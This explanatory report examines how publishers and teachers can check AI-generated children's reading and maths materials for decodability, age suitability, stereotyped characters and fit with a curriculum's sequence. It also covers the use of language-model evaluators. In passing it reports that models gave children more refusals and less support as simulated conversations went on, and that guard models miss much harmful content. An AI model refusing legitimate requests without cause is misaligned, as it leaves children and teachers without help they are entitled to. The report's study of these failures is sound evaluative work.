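Software can come close to determining whether a text uses only what a child has been taught to read. It needs a list of the letter patterns and their sounds taught up to a given lesson, and a second list of common words that the reading program teaches whole, such as "said". The software breaks each word into spellings and their sounds, then flags any word that contains a pair missing from the first list, unless the word is on the second.

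One kindergarten lesson in the Florida program comes after the children have learned a sound for every letter except q, v, x and z. The expert-written story for this lesson, about a yak that digs up a yam, has 74 words. Of these, 23 don't follow the letter sounds taught so far, even if "from" counts as regular. "The" accounts for 14 of the 23, and the others are "to", "into", "said", "are", "looks" and "sees". By that count the story is 69 percent decodable. If the children have learned "the", "to", "into", "said" and "are" as whole words, only "looks" and "sees" remain, and the figure rises to 97 percent.

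A percentage therefore means little without the lists used to calculate it. LitLab, which sells an AI tool for decodable stories, states in *AI and the Science of Reading* that its stories average more than 85 percent decodable when measured against a school's own program, compared with around 10 percent for ChatGPT's. LitLab is comparing itself with a competitor, and 10 percent is so low that it must depend heavily on the lesson and the method of counting. At 85 percent, a story as long as the one about the yak would still have 11 words that the child couldn't sound out.

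Checking a text against the spellings a child has learned nearly settles whether the child can read it, but English spelling is irregular. A child who has learned "ea" from "bead" can't yet read "bread", so the software must compare sounds as well as letters. The pronunciation of "wind" or "live" depends on the sentence, and invented names won't be in a pronouncing dictionary.

The Florida team used two standard software tools to check whether its stories covered each lesson's sounds, and the tools found almost no matches. This was partly because the curriculum lists entries such as "CVC words" (consonant, vowel, consonant, as in "yam"), which the tools couldn't interpret. The stories can hardly have been that bad, so the near-zero result reflects the matching more than the stories. A person would have to rewrite each program's lesson list once in a form that software can use. After that,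 checking another story would take almost no work.

### Why chatbots break the pattern

Linling Shen's team also asked its six tools for decodable passages. The tools included the requested letter patterns, but the passages often sounded stilted and had words of several syllables that a beginner might not be able to read. Julie Highsmith, the Florida first-grade teacher who uses Project Read, told Schwartz that when she and her colleagues used ordinary chatbots, the chatbots often got the phonics wrong by adding words with patterns the children hadn't mastered.

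It is much easier for a model to include one spelling pattern than to leave out every pattern a class hasn't learned. If a teacher asks for a story with short "a" words, a model can supply "cat" and "map", but the request doesn't rule out "monkey". To avoid such words, the model would need a full list of what the class has learned and would have to check every word against it while writing. Models also process text in chunks that are often whole words, which makes spelling rules harder for them to follow.

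For the strongest models, ignorance of phonics is no longer the main problem. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tested 119 models on 137 questions about English based on British teaching materials. The best models got more than 90 percent right. Small models varied widely, and the two best that would fit on a phone or tablet scored 92 and 73 percent. On Kiswahili questions based on Kenyan materials, the same two models scored only 52 and 41 percent.

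A model may know that two letters make one sound and still fail to write a page that avoids that spelling. The team is developing two harder tests. In the first, a model must find the words that a child at a given lesson can't yet decode, and in the second, it must write a text without such words. In the meantime, a tool that pairs a language model with the word-by-word check doesn't have to rely on the model's judgement, because the software can return the exact words that need replacing.

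Companies that specialise in decodable text say they do something similar. Project Read's chief executive, Vivek Ramakrishnan, told Schwartz that its AI learns from good examples and accounts for the order in which each curriculum introduces patterns. The company uses a human-built decodability assessment to refine the model and test its output.

*AI-Generated Decodable Texts*, an April 2026 conference paper by researchers developing their own generator, scored texts from three of these products (Ello, LitLab and Project Read) on 24 criteria. Ten criteria covered sounding out words, five meaning, four cultural relevance and five the platform itself. The texts did better on phonics than on meaning, but the phonics labels were broad. "Long vowels", for example, covers many different spellings. The texts often used long words and words with several meanings without giving the child any help.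 Most products also had only a few texts for any one feature, so a child who needed more practice on it might soon run out. Nine completed score sheets are too few to rank the three products but enough to show what a decodability percentage leaves out.

A word-by-word check doesn't catch words with two meanings. After a few weeks of phonics, a child could read "The bat is in the pen" perfectly while picturing a baseball bat or a flying animal, and a writing pen or a pigsty. Someone has to read the text to check for this kind of ambiguity.

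Teachers can do this reading for a short passage. ASCD's *How to Create Custom Decodable Texts in Minutes* suggests spending about ten minutes on each text, half of it on the teacher's edits. Anne Murphy Karabell, who studies early literacy at American University, told Schwartz that teachers should always check the output and consider which words the children will find hard. She has worked with three phonics programs and stresses that they differ, so a text that suits one class may contain patterns that a class on another program hasn't covered.

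Teachers can learn to judge such texts during their training. In *Elementary Pre-Service Teachers' Experiences Using ChatGPT to Generate Early Literacy Materials*, a 2026 study, fourteen trainee teachers made decodable texts with ChatGPT and, with a course to teach them, became better at using phonics assessment results to guide their prompts. A teacher without such a course usually has only the reading program's teaching guide, but that guide lists the week's phonics patterns, which the prompt needs to include.

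## Judging whether content suits a child's age

A text can match a child's reading level and still frighten, mislead or stereotype. TextProject's *The AI Story Problem* (2025) includes an AI-written story for fourth graders who aren't strong readers. In it, a boy called Marcus leaves New Orleans with his parents and his stuffed bear before Hurricane Katrina arrives. The storm destroys his house, and months later the family returns to rebuild. The story has 126 words in 15 sentences and a Flesch-Kincaid score of about 3.8, which is close to its target.

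The story contains no insults, violence or rude words, and many classes would read it without trouble. But a child whose home recently flooded might find it very upsetting. TextProject, a reading nonprofit, had almost the opposite complaint, that the story lacks the emotional depth of a good novel about the same storm. The story also leaves out the deaths of more than a thousand people. Most editors would probably leave them out for nine-year-olds too, but that is a decision about suitability, and here nobody consciously made it.

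### What a suitability reviewer looks for

The Texas suitability panels use the Texas Education Agency's *Instructional Materials Review and Approval* (2024), a rubric that the state board approved in November 2024. It lists seven categories of prohibited content. Reviewers check every item and record the location of each problem, down to the paragraph or photograph. A problem goes into the log even if only one reviewer flags it, and board members get a summary before they vote. This makes it harder to overlook a concern that only one reader notices, but it also puts one person's odd objection in the same log as a serious problem.

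Under the rubric, publishers may include violence, but they should show its cause and consequence and not use it for "unwholesome excitement or sensationalism". A chapter on Gettysburg could therefore pass if it explained why the armies fought and what happened to the wounded. A cheerful story in which knights knock each other off horses and nobody gets hurt might be harder to defend, even though it is less bloody.

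The stricter rules on sexual content prohibit any description or picture of sexual conduct unless the content standards require it, and material for prekindergarten to grade 3 may not teach about sexuality or reproduction. The rules on images specifically cover computer-generated ones. Publishers must also check in advance any outside web page their material links to, which would not be possible for a product that adds links during live generation.

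Much of the rest is about civics and politics. Materials may not teach that one race or sex is superior, use content from the 1619 Project (a New York Times project on slavery's place in American history) or favour a political ideology. They must respect parents' right to direct their children's moral and religious training. Nearly all must also show evidence of promoting patriotism, Texas history and free enterprise.

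The rubric has one short line on age, that content should match the intended audience's maturity. It has no specific item on fear, advertising or dangerous acts that a child might copy. Other rules for children's media cover some of these. Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, bars programmes made mainly for children from showing dangerous behaviour that children could easily copy, unless there is a strong editorial reason. It also bans product placement in children's programmes. Under similar rules for books, an editor would cut a story in which a boy wins at hide-and-seek by climbing into an old refrigerator, because a child who copied him could suffocate.

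### What filters take in and return

The simplest automatic check is a **blocked-word list**, which flags any words in a text that match the list. Microsoft's Reading Coach uses one. Such a list can catch swear words very reliably, but it may also flag harmless uses of a word, such as "breast" in a description of a robin. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research which found that these lists also removed harmless mentions of body parts and of people's identities.

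A **toxicity classifier** gives a passage a score, usually between 0 and 1. Developers train it on examples, often online comments, that people have labelled as insulting, threatening or hateful. A high score means the passage resembles those examples.

A **guard model** is a language model trained to moderate text. Llama Guard 3, from Meta, labels a user's request or another model's reply "safe" or "unsafe". For unsafe text, it also names the categories violated, according to *ExpGuard* (2026). Such a tool checks only for its own categories. For OpenAI's moderation tool, *LionGuard 2* (2025) lists sexual content, hate, harassment, self-harm and violence.

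Guard models also miss a lot of harmful content, which is what they are built to detect. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports tests in which Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5 percent of harmful items and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2 percent, partly because ShieldGemma covers only four types of harm. OLMo 2, a general-purpose model used as a moderator, failed to flag a sentence that contained no slur but said disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

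Image filters list the categories of harmful content they detect in a picture. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) found that current filters miss many harmful pictures and cannot reliably flag stereotypes.

Developers can give a model an **age-specific instruction** before it writes. For example, they might tell it that its reader is seven and that stories should end safely. This can prevent problems that filters aren't designed to detect, but the instruction doesn't assess the output, so someone still has to check whether the model followed it.

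The table compares the Texas rubric with these filters on seven common concerns.

| Concern | A page that would raise it | Texas rubric | Typical filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | A battle told as a thrilling game | Requires cause and consequence | Flags graphic descriptions |
| Sexual content | A second-grade page on reproduction | Prohibits it | Flags explicit material only |
| Fear | The storm that destroys Marcus's house | No specific item | No category |
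| Dangerous acts | The boy in the refrigerator | No specific item | Flags self-harm only |
| Stereotypes | A story in which only boys can mend the boat | Prohibits teaching that one sex or race is superior | Flags open hatred |
| Advertising | A maths problem that praises a brand of snack | No specific item | No category |
| Ideas beyond the child's stage | A kindergarten page on how the Sun will die | One general line on maturity | No category |

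### Why a toxicity score near zero is weak evidence

Shen and colleagues trained small models to write phonics stories and measured the stories' safety with Detoxify, a toxicity classifier. The average scores in their main results ranged from 0.00 to 0.06, and they concluded that the stories had almost no discernible safety issues.

Averages can hide a few bad stories, so the team also read the ones with unusually high scores. Some had lines such as "you're too fat", which could hurt a child who is sensitive about weight. Others scored highly because something smelled "too stinky", the story included unfriendly rats, or a pig could gag, which most six-year-olds would enjoy.

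The team found five or fewer stories with such content in each set of 1,290. That rate is low, but at five in 1,290, a class that read one story a day for a 180-day school year would have about a 50 percent chance of encountering at least one. The count also comes only from stories that the classifier scored highly. A story about a child lost in a forest at night could be much more frightening and still score close to zero because it contains no rude language.

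Toxicity, like the Spache score, helped decide which stories counted most in training, so it is not an independent test. The researchers recommend adult oversight, stricter rules on insults about appearance, and safety checks for more than toxicity.

### Tests designed around children

Researchers have begun to test whether models treat children differently from adults. *LLM Safety for Children* (2025) proposed a list of content harms specific to children because no comprehensive list existed. *SproutBench* (2025) tested whether replies support a child's development, with separate questions for different age groups.

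Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, wrote 500 questions that a child aged 7 to 11 might ask and put them to 13 AI models. They asked each question plainly, in wording that suggested a child was speaking, and plainly with an added instruction that gave the child's age. Another AI model scored the replies from 1 to 5 on qualities such as safety, suitable language and emotional support.

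The models averaged between 2.74 and 3.31 on the plain questions. With the age instruction, every model scored above 3.8 and the best reached 4.98. The most common fault in replies to plain questions, at 88 percent, was a poor fit with the child's stage of development. That figure is less serious than it looks, because the plain questions gave no sign that the reader was a child, but it does show what happens when a developer leaves out the reader's age.

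Wording that hinted at a child reduced most faults, but the share of replies with factual errors rose from 3.4 to 7.6 percent. Simplifying an explanation may have introduced mistakes, as it can with science passages. Over conversations of five questions from a simulated child, the quality of replies often declined, mainly because the models refused more and gave less emotional support. Stating the child's age raised the scores but did not significantly slow the decline.

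*We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* (Herlin) reports a broader test covering 25 kinds of risk, in which the average model failed nearly half of the scenarios. Telling the models the child's age improved scores by 26 points on average, but by only 8 points on bias and societal harm. The models were already relatively good at avoiding bias, so they had less room to improve. Newer models were not always better, since GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2. Content filters do not catch developmental harms, such as vocabulary that is too advanced or an AI that gives answers instead of guiding the child, and KORA, the project behind the test, says app developers overlook these harms most often.

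*CAREBench* (2026), which tests whether models recognise risky conversations with children before any harm is obvious, found failure rates from 2 to 58 percent among seven leading models. A school that buys a story generator may not know which of these models it runs on.

Using a child's account with a filter on does not solve the problem either. According to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026), Common Sense Media ran more than 2,600 searches on Google accounts for 11- and 15-year-olds with SafeSearch on. The AI search features failed all five of the organization's tests for severe harms and gave right and wrong answers with similar confidence.

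These tests mostly cover conversations. A model that handles a distressed child well may still write a dull or frightening bedtime story, so the scores are better evidence about tutoring products than about books and worksheets.

### Whose judgement counts

Suppose an eight-year-old third grader asks how babies are made. Arif and colleagues favour a simple, concrete and supportive explanation that leaves out adult detail and points the child to a trusted adult. The Texas rubric excludes the topic from material for that grade. A reviewer following Arif and colleagues could therefore rate a reply highly while a reviewer using the Texas rubric flagged it, even if both agreed it was accurate, because they disagree about who should explain this to a child and when.

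Parents have a strong claim to judge what suits their child because they know the child. Marcus's story is fine for most nine-year-olds, but a parent is the person most likely to know if it isn't fine for their own. A parent who objects to a story for the whole class, however, is deciding for other families too. Some children's questions are also about their parents. Arif and colleagues examined 65 replies to children whose parent or relative might be harming them, and about a quarter advised talking to a parent or family member without excluding the person who might be causing the harm.

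Teachers know the class and the purpose of the lesson, and they can prepare pupils for a sad chapter or skip it. But parents will blame them if they misjudge what suits the class, so they may avoid subjects that children could handle.

Psychologists can say what children of a given age usually understand and fear. A child psychologist and a second reviewer trained in psychology checked the questions and marking criteria that Arif and colleagues used. This expertise helps identify content that is too frightening or too advanced for a child, but it can't settle whether a school should teach patriotism or religion. Parents and clinicians both judged responses for *CAREBench*, which seems sensible for questions of safety.

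Adding reviewers does not always make the answer clearer. When Arif and colleagues asked three people to choose the better of two replies to a child, agreement was only moderate. They also had three reviewers for each of four countries judge whether replies suited the local culture. Agreement ranged from 62 percent for China to 33 percent for Nigeria, so one Nigerian reviewer's judgment would not have reliably predicted what the other two thought.

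The case for politically appointed panels is that public schools spend public money. Elected board members nominate the Texas reviewers, and voters who dislike the results can replace the board. The risk is that panels will call material unsuitable because it conflicts with the majority's politics. The rubric cites *Island Trees School District v. Pico*, a 1982 Supreme Court case in which a plurality said schools could remove vulgar or educationally unsuitable material but could not discriminate by viewpoint. That case concerned library books, and states have more freedom over what their schools teach. Still, the rubric requires evidence that a book promotes free enterprise, which goes beyond whether the book suits a child's age.

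Most disputes over age suitability are about sex, religion and politics. Very few people on any side would defend the refrigerator story, yet neither the Texas rubric nor a typical filter has a category for it. Adding one would be an easy improvement.

### Stereotypes that one story can't show

In August 2026, news coverage drew attention to a study on the lack of female animals in AI-generated children's stories. *AI-Generated Children's Stories Contain Bizarre Patterns* (Landymore, 2026) described the study as awaiting peer review, but the study had already appeared at a peer-reviewed conference in June.

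Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, gave six models the start of a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere, such as a river or a kitchen, and had them continue it in up to three sentences. The team used seven animals, four places and up to three randomness settings, and repeated each combination 50 times, which produced 23,800 stories. They then used software to find the pronouns that referred to the animal. An earlier survey had given 1,327 people an almost identical opening, set at the river.

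| Who continued the story | Male (%) | Female (%) | Neutral or no pronoun (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, river stories | 39.8 | 13.4 | 46.7 |
| Six models, river stories | 31.6 | 2.8 | 65.6 |
| Six models, all stories | 40.6 | 2.2 | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.2 | 1.8 | 33.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.3 | 3.8 | 62.0 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 27.9 | 0.2 | 71.9 |

People also preferred male animals, by about 3 to 1. In the models' stories the ratio was about 19 to 1. Only 8 of 3,400 bears were female, and all nine of Mistral's female animals were cats. On the river stories, which make the fairest comparison, people wrote a female character about five times as often as the models did. The models also wrote fewer male characters than people did, and used "it" or the animal's name much more often. Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers encouraged neutral language to reduce bias. If so, it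 removed most of the female characters but left many of the male ones.

The study tested very short continuations, not whole books, and newer models have since replaced most of the ones it used. Newer models may not be better, though, since GPT-5.1 wrote male animals far more often than the older GPT-4o, which did so in 40.2 percent of stories. Published books are unbalanced too. In an earlier study by Walsh's team, which Landymore describes, 300 children's books used "he" for animals about twice as often as "she".

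A parent who reads one story about a male bear has no reason to complain, because plenty of good stories have male bears. Even ten stories without a female animal would be weak evidence of a pattern, because at the rate in the survey, ten stories by people would also lack one about 24 percent of the time. With thirty stories, that chance falls to about 1 percent, so the parent would have good reason to suspect a pattern.

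Some patterns take hundreds of stories to detect. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) analysed 62,873 bedtime stories that 16 models wrote for either a daughter or a son. Stories for sons had about 9 percent more words about acting and achieving, and about 7 percent fewer about caring and relationships. In the same stories, words suggesting assertiveness were 19 percent more common and words suggesting sociability were 14 percent less common.

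Stories for sons used 34.9 words about acting and achieving per 1,000, and stories for daughters used 32.1. The difference is less than half a word in a 150-word story, so even a careful editor couldn't see it by reading one story. If the counts varied only by chance, a researcher would need about 470 stories for sons and 470 for daughters to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

It is less clear how much such a difference matters. Three reviewers compared 50 pairs of stories and largely agreed on which story in a pair showed more action or more warmth. Their judgements matched the word counts fairly well for warmth but poorly for action. Muthukumarana and colleagues did not measure any effect on children or test whether stories by human authors show the same difference. If anyone notices it, it would most likely be a child who hears a generated story every night for years.

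A suitability panel has no easy way to report a shortage of female characters across a batch of stories. Texas reviewers must give the page and paragraph of anything they flag, but this problem is visible only when someone counts the characters in the whole batch, which software can do quickly. A product could also choose each animal's gender at random before the model starts writing, much as code can choose the numbers for a maths problem. That would even out the pronouns, but the animals might still have stereotyped roles, with female bears making friends while male bears mend the boat.

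## Keeping books, lessons and a school year coherent

An accurate, readable and suitable worksheet can still confuse a class if it doesn't fit what the class has done before. Curriculum editors check for coherence within a text, within a lesson and across a school year. The risk of incoherence grows from text to lesson to year, because a teacher who asks a model for a worksheet usually describes only that worksheet.

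### Within a text

In a coherent text, each sentence picks up something from the one before. Compare two passages for beginning readers:

- Beavers build dams. The dams slow the river. The slower river spreads into a pond.
- Beavers build with sticks. The water slows. A pond forms.

In the longer passage, the repeated words "dams" and "river" help the child connect the dam to the pond. The shorter one repeats nothing and never mentions a dam, so the child has to work out why the water slows. Yet the shorter passage scores about two grades easier on Flesch-Kincaid (−0.1 versus 2.1).

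In *Simplifying Middle-Grade Texts Using AI Extensions*, Heidi Anne Mesmer and Elfrieda Hiebert measured this kind of repetition in texts that Brisk Teaching had rewritten for younger grades. Five of their six measures improved. The new texts had easier and more concrete words, more verbs that express causes, fewer words before the main verb and fewer modifiers on each noun.

The sixth measure, the overlap of words between sentences, fell. Children who know little about a topic rely on this overlap the most, and teachers often simplify texts for those children. The texts also became shorter, which could give children less practice at sustained reading. Mesmer and Hiebert did not test the texts on children, so their study doesn't show whether the easier words make up for the reduced overlap.

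A story can lose the links between its events in the same way. In *AI and Reading Comprehension*, Shanahan (2026) had ChatGPT rewrite a page of *Little House on the Prairie* for third and fourth graders. In the original, wild animals won't stay where there are so many people, and "Pa did not like to stay, either." In ChatGPT's version, the animals are leaving and "Pa didn't like that." The word "either" showed that Pa wanted to leave for the same reason as the animals. In the rewrite, he seems annoyed that they are leaving, and the reason for the family's journey is harder to see. Shanahan, who writes about reading instruction, would object even to a perfect rewrite in a reading lesson, because he thinks children learn more from harder texts.

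An editor checks what each "it", "he" or "that" in a text refers to. For a story, the editor also keeps a sheet of names, ages, clothes and places, and compares every page with it. This comparison would have caught the changes to characters' names partway through a story that Houston parents complained about.

Pictures need the same sheet. If a publisher asks an image generator for "a girl with red boots" on each of 12 pages, it may get 12 different girls, because many girls fit the description. Giving the generator a reference picture of the character helps a lot. The editor should still lay all 12 pages side by side, since a missing plait or an extra button is hard to notice when looking at one page at a time.

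### Within a lesson

A lesson is coherent when its explanation, exercises and test all serve the same aim. Suppose a lesson aims to teach pupils to compare two fractions by deciding whether each is more or less than one half. The explanation uses a number line marked at one half, but the exercises ask pupils to shade fractions of a circle, and the test asks them to define "numerator". Each activity is reasonable on its own, but a pupil could do well on the test without being able to compare two fractions.

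The editor writes the aim in one sentence and checks each exercise and test question against it. A pupil who has met the aim should be able to answer the question, and a pupil who hasn't should usually get it wrong, but neither is true of the definition question.

Generated lessons are prone to mismatched parts when a teacher requests the explanation, exercises and quiz separately or from different tools. If each request asks only for "fractions, fourth grade", the three parts may share nothing but the topic and grade level. Stating the lesson's aim in every request is an easy fix.

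### Across a year

Each unit in a good curriculum uses what came before. The editor's main tool for checking this is a scope-and-sequence chart. The scope is what the class will learn, and the sequence is the order. Part of an imaginary chart for fourth-grade mathematics might look like this:

| Month | What the class learns | What it builds on |
|---|---|---|
| September | Multiples and factor pairs | Multiplication facts from third grade |
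| October | Comparing fractions with one half | Fractions on a number line from third grade |
| November | Measuring angles | Whole-number addition |
| December | Rewriting fractions with a common denominator to compare them | Multiples from September |

In October, the teacher asks a model for a worksheet on comparing fractions. The worksheet begins with a worked example that compares 3/8 and 4/6 by rewriting them as 9/24 and 16/24, which shows that 4/6 is larger. Ten similar problems and an answer key follow.

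The worksheet does very well on every check limited to the page itself. The arithmetic is right, and a program that recomputes the answers will confirm the key. The sentences are short, and nothing in it could upset a nine-year-old. The example, problems and key all practise the same skill. The worksheet also matches the content standards. Many states based their standards on the Common Core, which has one fourth-grade standard for comparing fractions that covers both common denominators and comparison with one half.

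The editor lists every term, method and diagram on the worksheet and looks up when the class first meets each one. The children would get the worksheet in October, after they learn multiples in September but two months before they learn common denominators.

Pupils could still do a few of the problems in October by comparing each fraction with one half. For example, 3/8 is less than one half and 4/6 is more. But 5/8 and 2/3 are both more than one half, so pupils would need to convert them to 15/24 and 16/24. The teacher can save the worksheet for December or ask for a new one in which each pair has one fraction below one half and one above.

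Software could do part of this check by searching for terms such as "common denominator". That search would miss this worksheet, which uses the method without naming it, so a person or a language model has to recognise the method first.

The same worksheet would be fine in October at a school that teaches common denominators in September. *EduGraph* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mapped 527 Chinese textbook volumes from 18 publishers and editions onto one list of concepts. Among pairs of concepts taught in the same grade, 15.9 percent came in opposite orders in different publishers' books. Of the concepts that several publishers covered, 29.4 percent first appeared in different grades. These books follow one set of national standards, so the differences could well be larger in the United States, where each state sets its own. Even if a model's general knowledge of mathematics teaching is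 excellent, it isn't enough to determine which order a particular class is following.

### How well generated lessons fit

Most research on this question covers single texts or single lessons. The COGENT study by Liu and colleagues compared science passages from plain requests with passages from detailed requests that included goals from national science standards. Passages from plain requests averaged 4.08 out of 5 for curriculum alignment, and those from detailed requests averaged 4.62.

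The team also compared generated passages with the 50 by human authors, using the same topics and lengths. The human passages averaged 3.49, those from plain requests 3.23 and those from detailed requests 4.15. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the detailed requests included the goals that the scoring model used, and the human authors may have been writing for other goals. Liu and colleagues note that the topics they took from the human passages fitted the standards poorly in grades 3 to 5.

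In another of their tests, which is harder to pass by repeating the request, a model read each passage and chose which of several related curriculum items the passage taught. It chose correctly for 65 percent of GPT-4o's passages from plain requests and 79 percent of those from detailed ones. So even when the request stated the goal, about one passage in five seemed to teach something else. The team judged each passage separately, so every passage in a set could score 5 even if several explained the same idea.

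*Connecting Feedback to Choice* (Sarkar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-written mathematics lesson plans with plans by professional curriculum designers. The designers' plans came from free published sources such as Illustrative Mathematics. The AI plans came from GPT-4 with customised instructions and from LLaMA 2, an open model that the researchers had trained further on expert plans. Sixteen experienced educators judged 529 pairs of plans without knowing who or what had written each plan.

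| Part of the lesson | Preferred the designers' plan to GPT-4's (%) | Preferred the designers' plan to LLaMA 2's (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 64.1 | 56.8 |
| Main tasks | 67.0 | 59.5 |
| Closing activity | 40.3 | 42.1 |
| Overall quality | 63.6 | 55.8 |

The designers did best on the main tasks and the warm-up, which should connect the lesson to what pupils already know. Their lead was clearest in elementary school. In middle school the educators slightly preferred GPT-4's plans, although that result comes from only 28 pairs.

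Both models are very old, and current ones would probably do better. But the educators saw only a title, a standard and some objectives beside each pair of plans. They did not see the unit the lesson belonged to, so a designer's plan got no credit for preparing pupils for next week's lesson.

Trainee teachers are an easier comparison for AI than professional designers. In *Bots and Beginners* (Kessner and Kaka, 2025), ten teacher educators rated three AI-written social studies plans and three by trainees, again without knowing which was which. They scored the AI plans higher on a rubric that included coherence. Six plans are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is consistent with Sarkar and colleagues' findings if the models plan better than beginners and worse than professionals.

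*An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (2025) summarises an experiment in which one group of pupils followed a five-week mathematics unit planned entirely by ChatGPT and another followed their teachers' plans. Both groups improved a great deal, and their final scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.400).

The summary's conclusion that the AI plans were at least as effective is too strong. The reported statistics imply that only about 40 pupils took part. With 20 in each group, a study would miss a difference of half a standard deviation about two times in three, and that is a large difference for a teaching method. The study also covered only five weeks on one topic, so the plans had little chance to clash with the rest of the year.

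Nobody seems to have compared a full year of generated lessons with a published curriculum. EdReports found that schools have no consistent way to judge whether an AI feature preserves a curriculum's coherence.

### Giving the model a map

The most developed remedy is to give the model the teaching sequence as data. Learning Commons, the education program of the philanthropic Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, publishes a Knowledge Graph for this purpose. This database consists mostly of content standards and the smaller skills within them, with links showing which ones build towards others.

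Learning Commons' *generating prerequisite practice questions*, a tutorial for developers, shows how a product would use links between standards. A program looks up a sixth-grade standard on common factors, follows its links back to a fourth-grade standard on factors and multiples and a fifth-grade one on writing expressions, and collects the skills that make up each. It then gives all of this to a model and asks for three practice questions on the sixth-grade standard.

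In the tutorial's sample output, only one of the three questions practises the sixth-grade skill, while the other two practise the earlier skills. That might suit a pupil who needs revision, but it doesn't quite match the request. The tutorial uses GPT-4, and a current model would probably follow the request more closely.

Learning Commons links an earlier standard to a later one when learning the first might help with the second. It cautions that these links don't mark strict prerequisites, so a child may manage the later standard without mastering the earlier one.

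Links between standards would not have caught the October worksheet, because both ways of comparing fractions belong to the same standard. Learning Commons' *Curriculum alignment* describes a similar problem, a correct fractions worksheet that misses the diagram, vocabulary or order a particular lesson has established. To fix this, the Knowledge Graph also holds data on some actual curricula, so a product can look up a lesson and get its standard, its vocabulary, and the lessons before and after it.

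The standards data is open, but access to the curriculum data is restricted. Millions of teachers could in principle use the standards data through a chatbot, since Learning Commons' *News & Updates* reports that the data supports Claude for Teachers, and Learning Commons has also connected it to ChatGPT for K-12 Teachers. But Anthropic's *Learning Commons* page lists only three lookups for the Claude connection: the wording of a standard, its component skills and its place in a progression. None retrieves a lesson from the curriculum a class is using.

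There is little evidence that the Knowledge Graph improves lessons. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative says in its launch announcement, *Scaling Proven Learning Practices* (2025), that the graph makes AI-generated content more accurate, but gives no figures. The COGENT results suggest that putting standards into a request helps. Two studies of other maps, both based on Chinese curricula, came closer to testing sequence.

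Jin and colleagues gave nine models a pupil's history and asked what the teacher should do next, such as explain further or review an earlier topic. They then added information from their map and a structured record of the pupil's work. On 500 new cases, the models' agreement with answers that two teachers had confirmed rose by an average of 8.8 percentage points for the three small models and 2.7 for the six large ones. The gain for the large models was not statistically significant in one of two tests. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, got worse. In one case, the map had no entry for the pupil's topic, and the model recommended a review that was not in the reference answer.

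*PersonaPath* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from COGENT's) asked models to plan, step by step, what a simulated learner should study to reach a goal. When a small model could look up relevant parts of the curriculum, the share of its paths that used real topics in a permissible order rose from 39.7 to 73.8 percent. But with or without the lookup, only about 3 percent of its paths also suited the learner and reached the goal efficiently. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, kept to a valid order in 90.9 percent of its paths without the lookup.

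Large models therefore seem to need less help with the general order of a subject, but they lack the order that a particular class is following. This is also the hardest part of a map to build automatically. When teachers checked a sample of Jin and colleagues' map, they confirmed 93.2 percent of the links between a concept and its prerequisites. For links between textbook chapters and the concepts they teach, the teachers confirmed 85.3 percent of those they could judge, or 61.0 percent if the doubtful ones count as wrong.

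### Leaving the sequence to the teacher

A teacher who knows the class may not need any of this. An experienced fourth-grade teacher would see 9/24 on the October worksheet, remember that common denominators come in December, and ask for a new version within a minute. The teacher also knows things that aren't on any chart, for example that the class is three weeks behind or that half the pupils missed the lesson on number lines.

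Teachers can also give the model this knowledge. For *AI Predicting Lesson Plans*, Bialik, Jackson and Dietiker (2026) gave ChatGPT o3 plans that two high school mathematics teachers had written for other materials, and an interview about how each one teaches. The model's plans for new material closely resembled the teachers' own in how they introduced old and new content. The study covers only two teachers, and a plan that resembles a teacher's own may share its weaknesses. But it suggests that pasting a few old plans, or half a page of the scope-and-sequence chart, into the request could supply much of what the model lacks.

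This works less well for new teachers, who may never have taught the December unit. In an article by the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (2025), an educator says that no first-year teacher can build a quality curriculum. The organisation was developing the Knowledge Graph, so it has an interest in that argument, but few experienced teachers would disagree. Even a veteran who knows fourth grade thoroughly may have only a rough idea of the methods the third-grade teachers used.

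When a child works alone with a product that generates content live, no teacher is there to match the content to the class's sequence. If the child asks a tutoring program for help comparing fractions in October, the explanation may rely on material the class won't reach until December. Such a product needs the class's sequence in its data, or at least a setting where the teacher can enter the current unit.

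## Reviewing large volumes with language models and human samples

One person reading 1,000 generated passages at five minutes each would need about 83 hours, so a publisher generating that many every week would outpace a single reader. A second language model could read everything and send only the doubtful passages to a person. How well this works depends on how often the second model is right and how carefully people read what it sends them.

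### Building an automated evaluator

An automated evaluator is a language model instructed to score a text against a written rubric. For example, a publisher might want one that finds passages that assume knowledge a third grader doesn't have.

Experts first write the rubric, with a description and an example for each score. They then use it to label a few hundred sample passages, ideally with two experts labeling each. If two experienced teachers often score the same passage differently, the rubric is probably too vague, and no model could match both teachers' scores.

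Next, a developer turns the rubric into instructions for the model and adds a few labelled passages as examples. The model scores other passages from the sample, and the developer compares its scores with the experts'. Where they differ, the developer reads the model's explanations and rewrites the instructions. After several rounds, the instructions may work better on those passages than on new ones, so the final test needs labelled passages that the developer hasn't used.

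This comparison measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes an AI judge of teaching videos that found a mistake in a biology lesson. The narrator said that cells copy their DNA during the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but they copy it before meiosis begins. All 12 human experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. If their scores had been the only standard, the judge would have lost marks for identifying the error.

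### Learning Commons' grade-level evaluator

Learning Commons, the publisher of the Knowledge Graph, also builds evaluators for companies that make AI teaching tools. It points out that readability formulas can put the children's comic novel *Diary of a Wimpy Kid* in the same band as *Fahrenheit 451*, a novel about a society that burns books.

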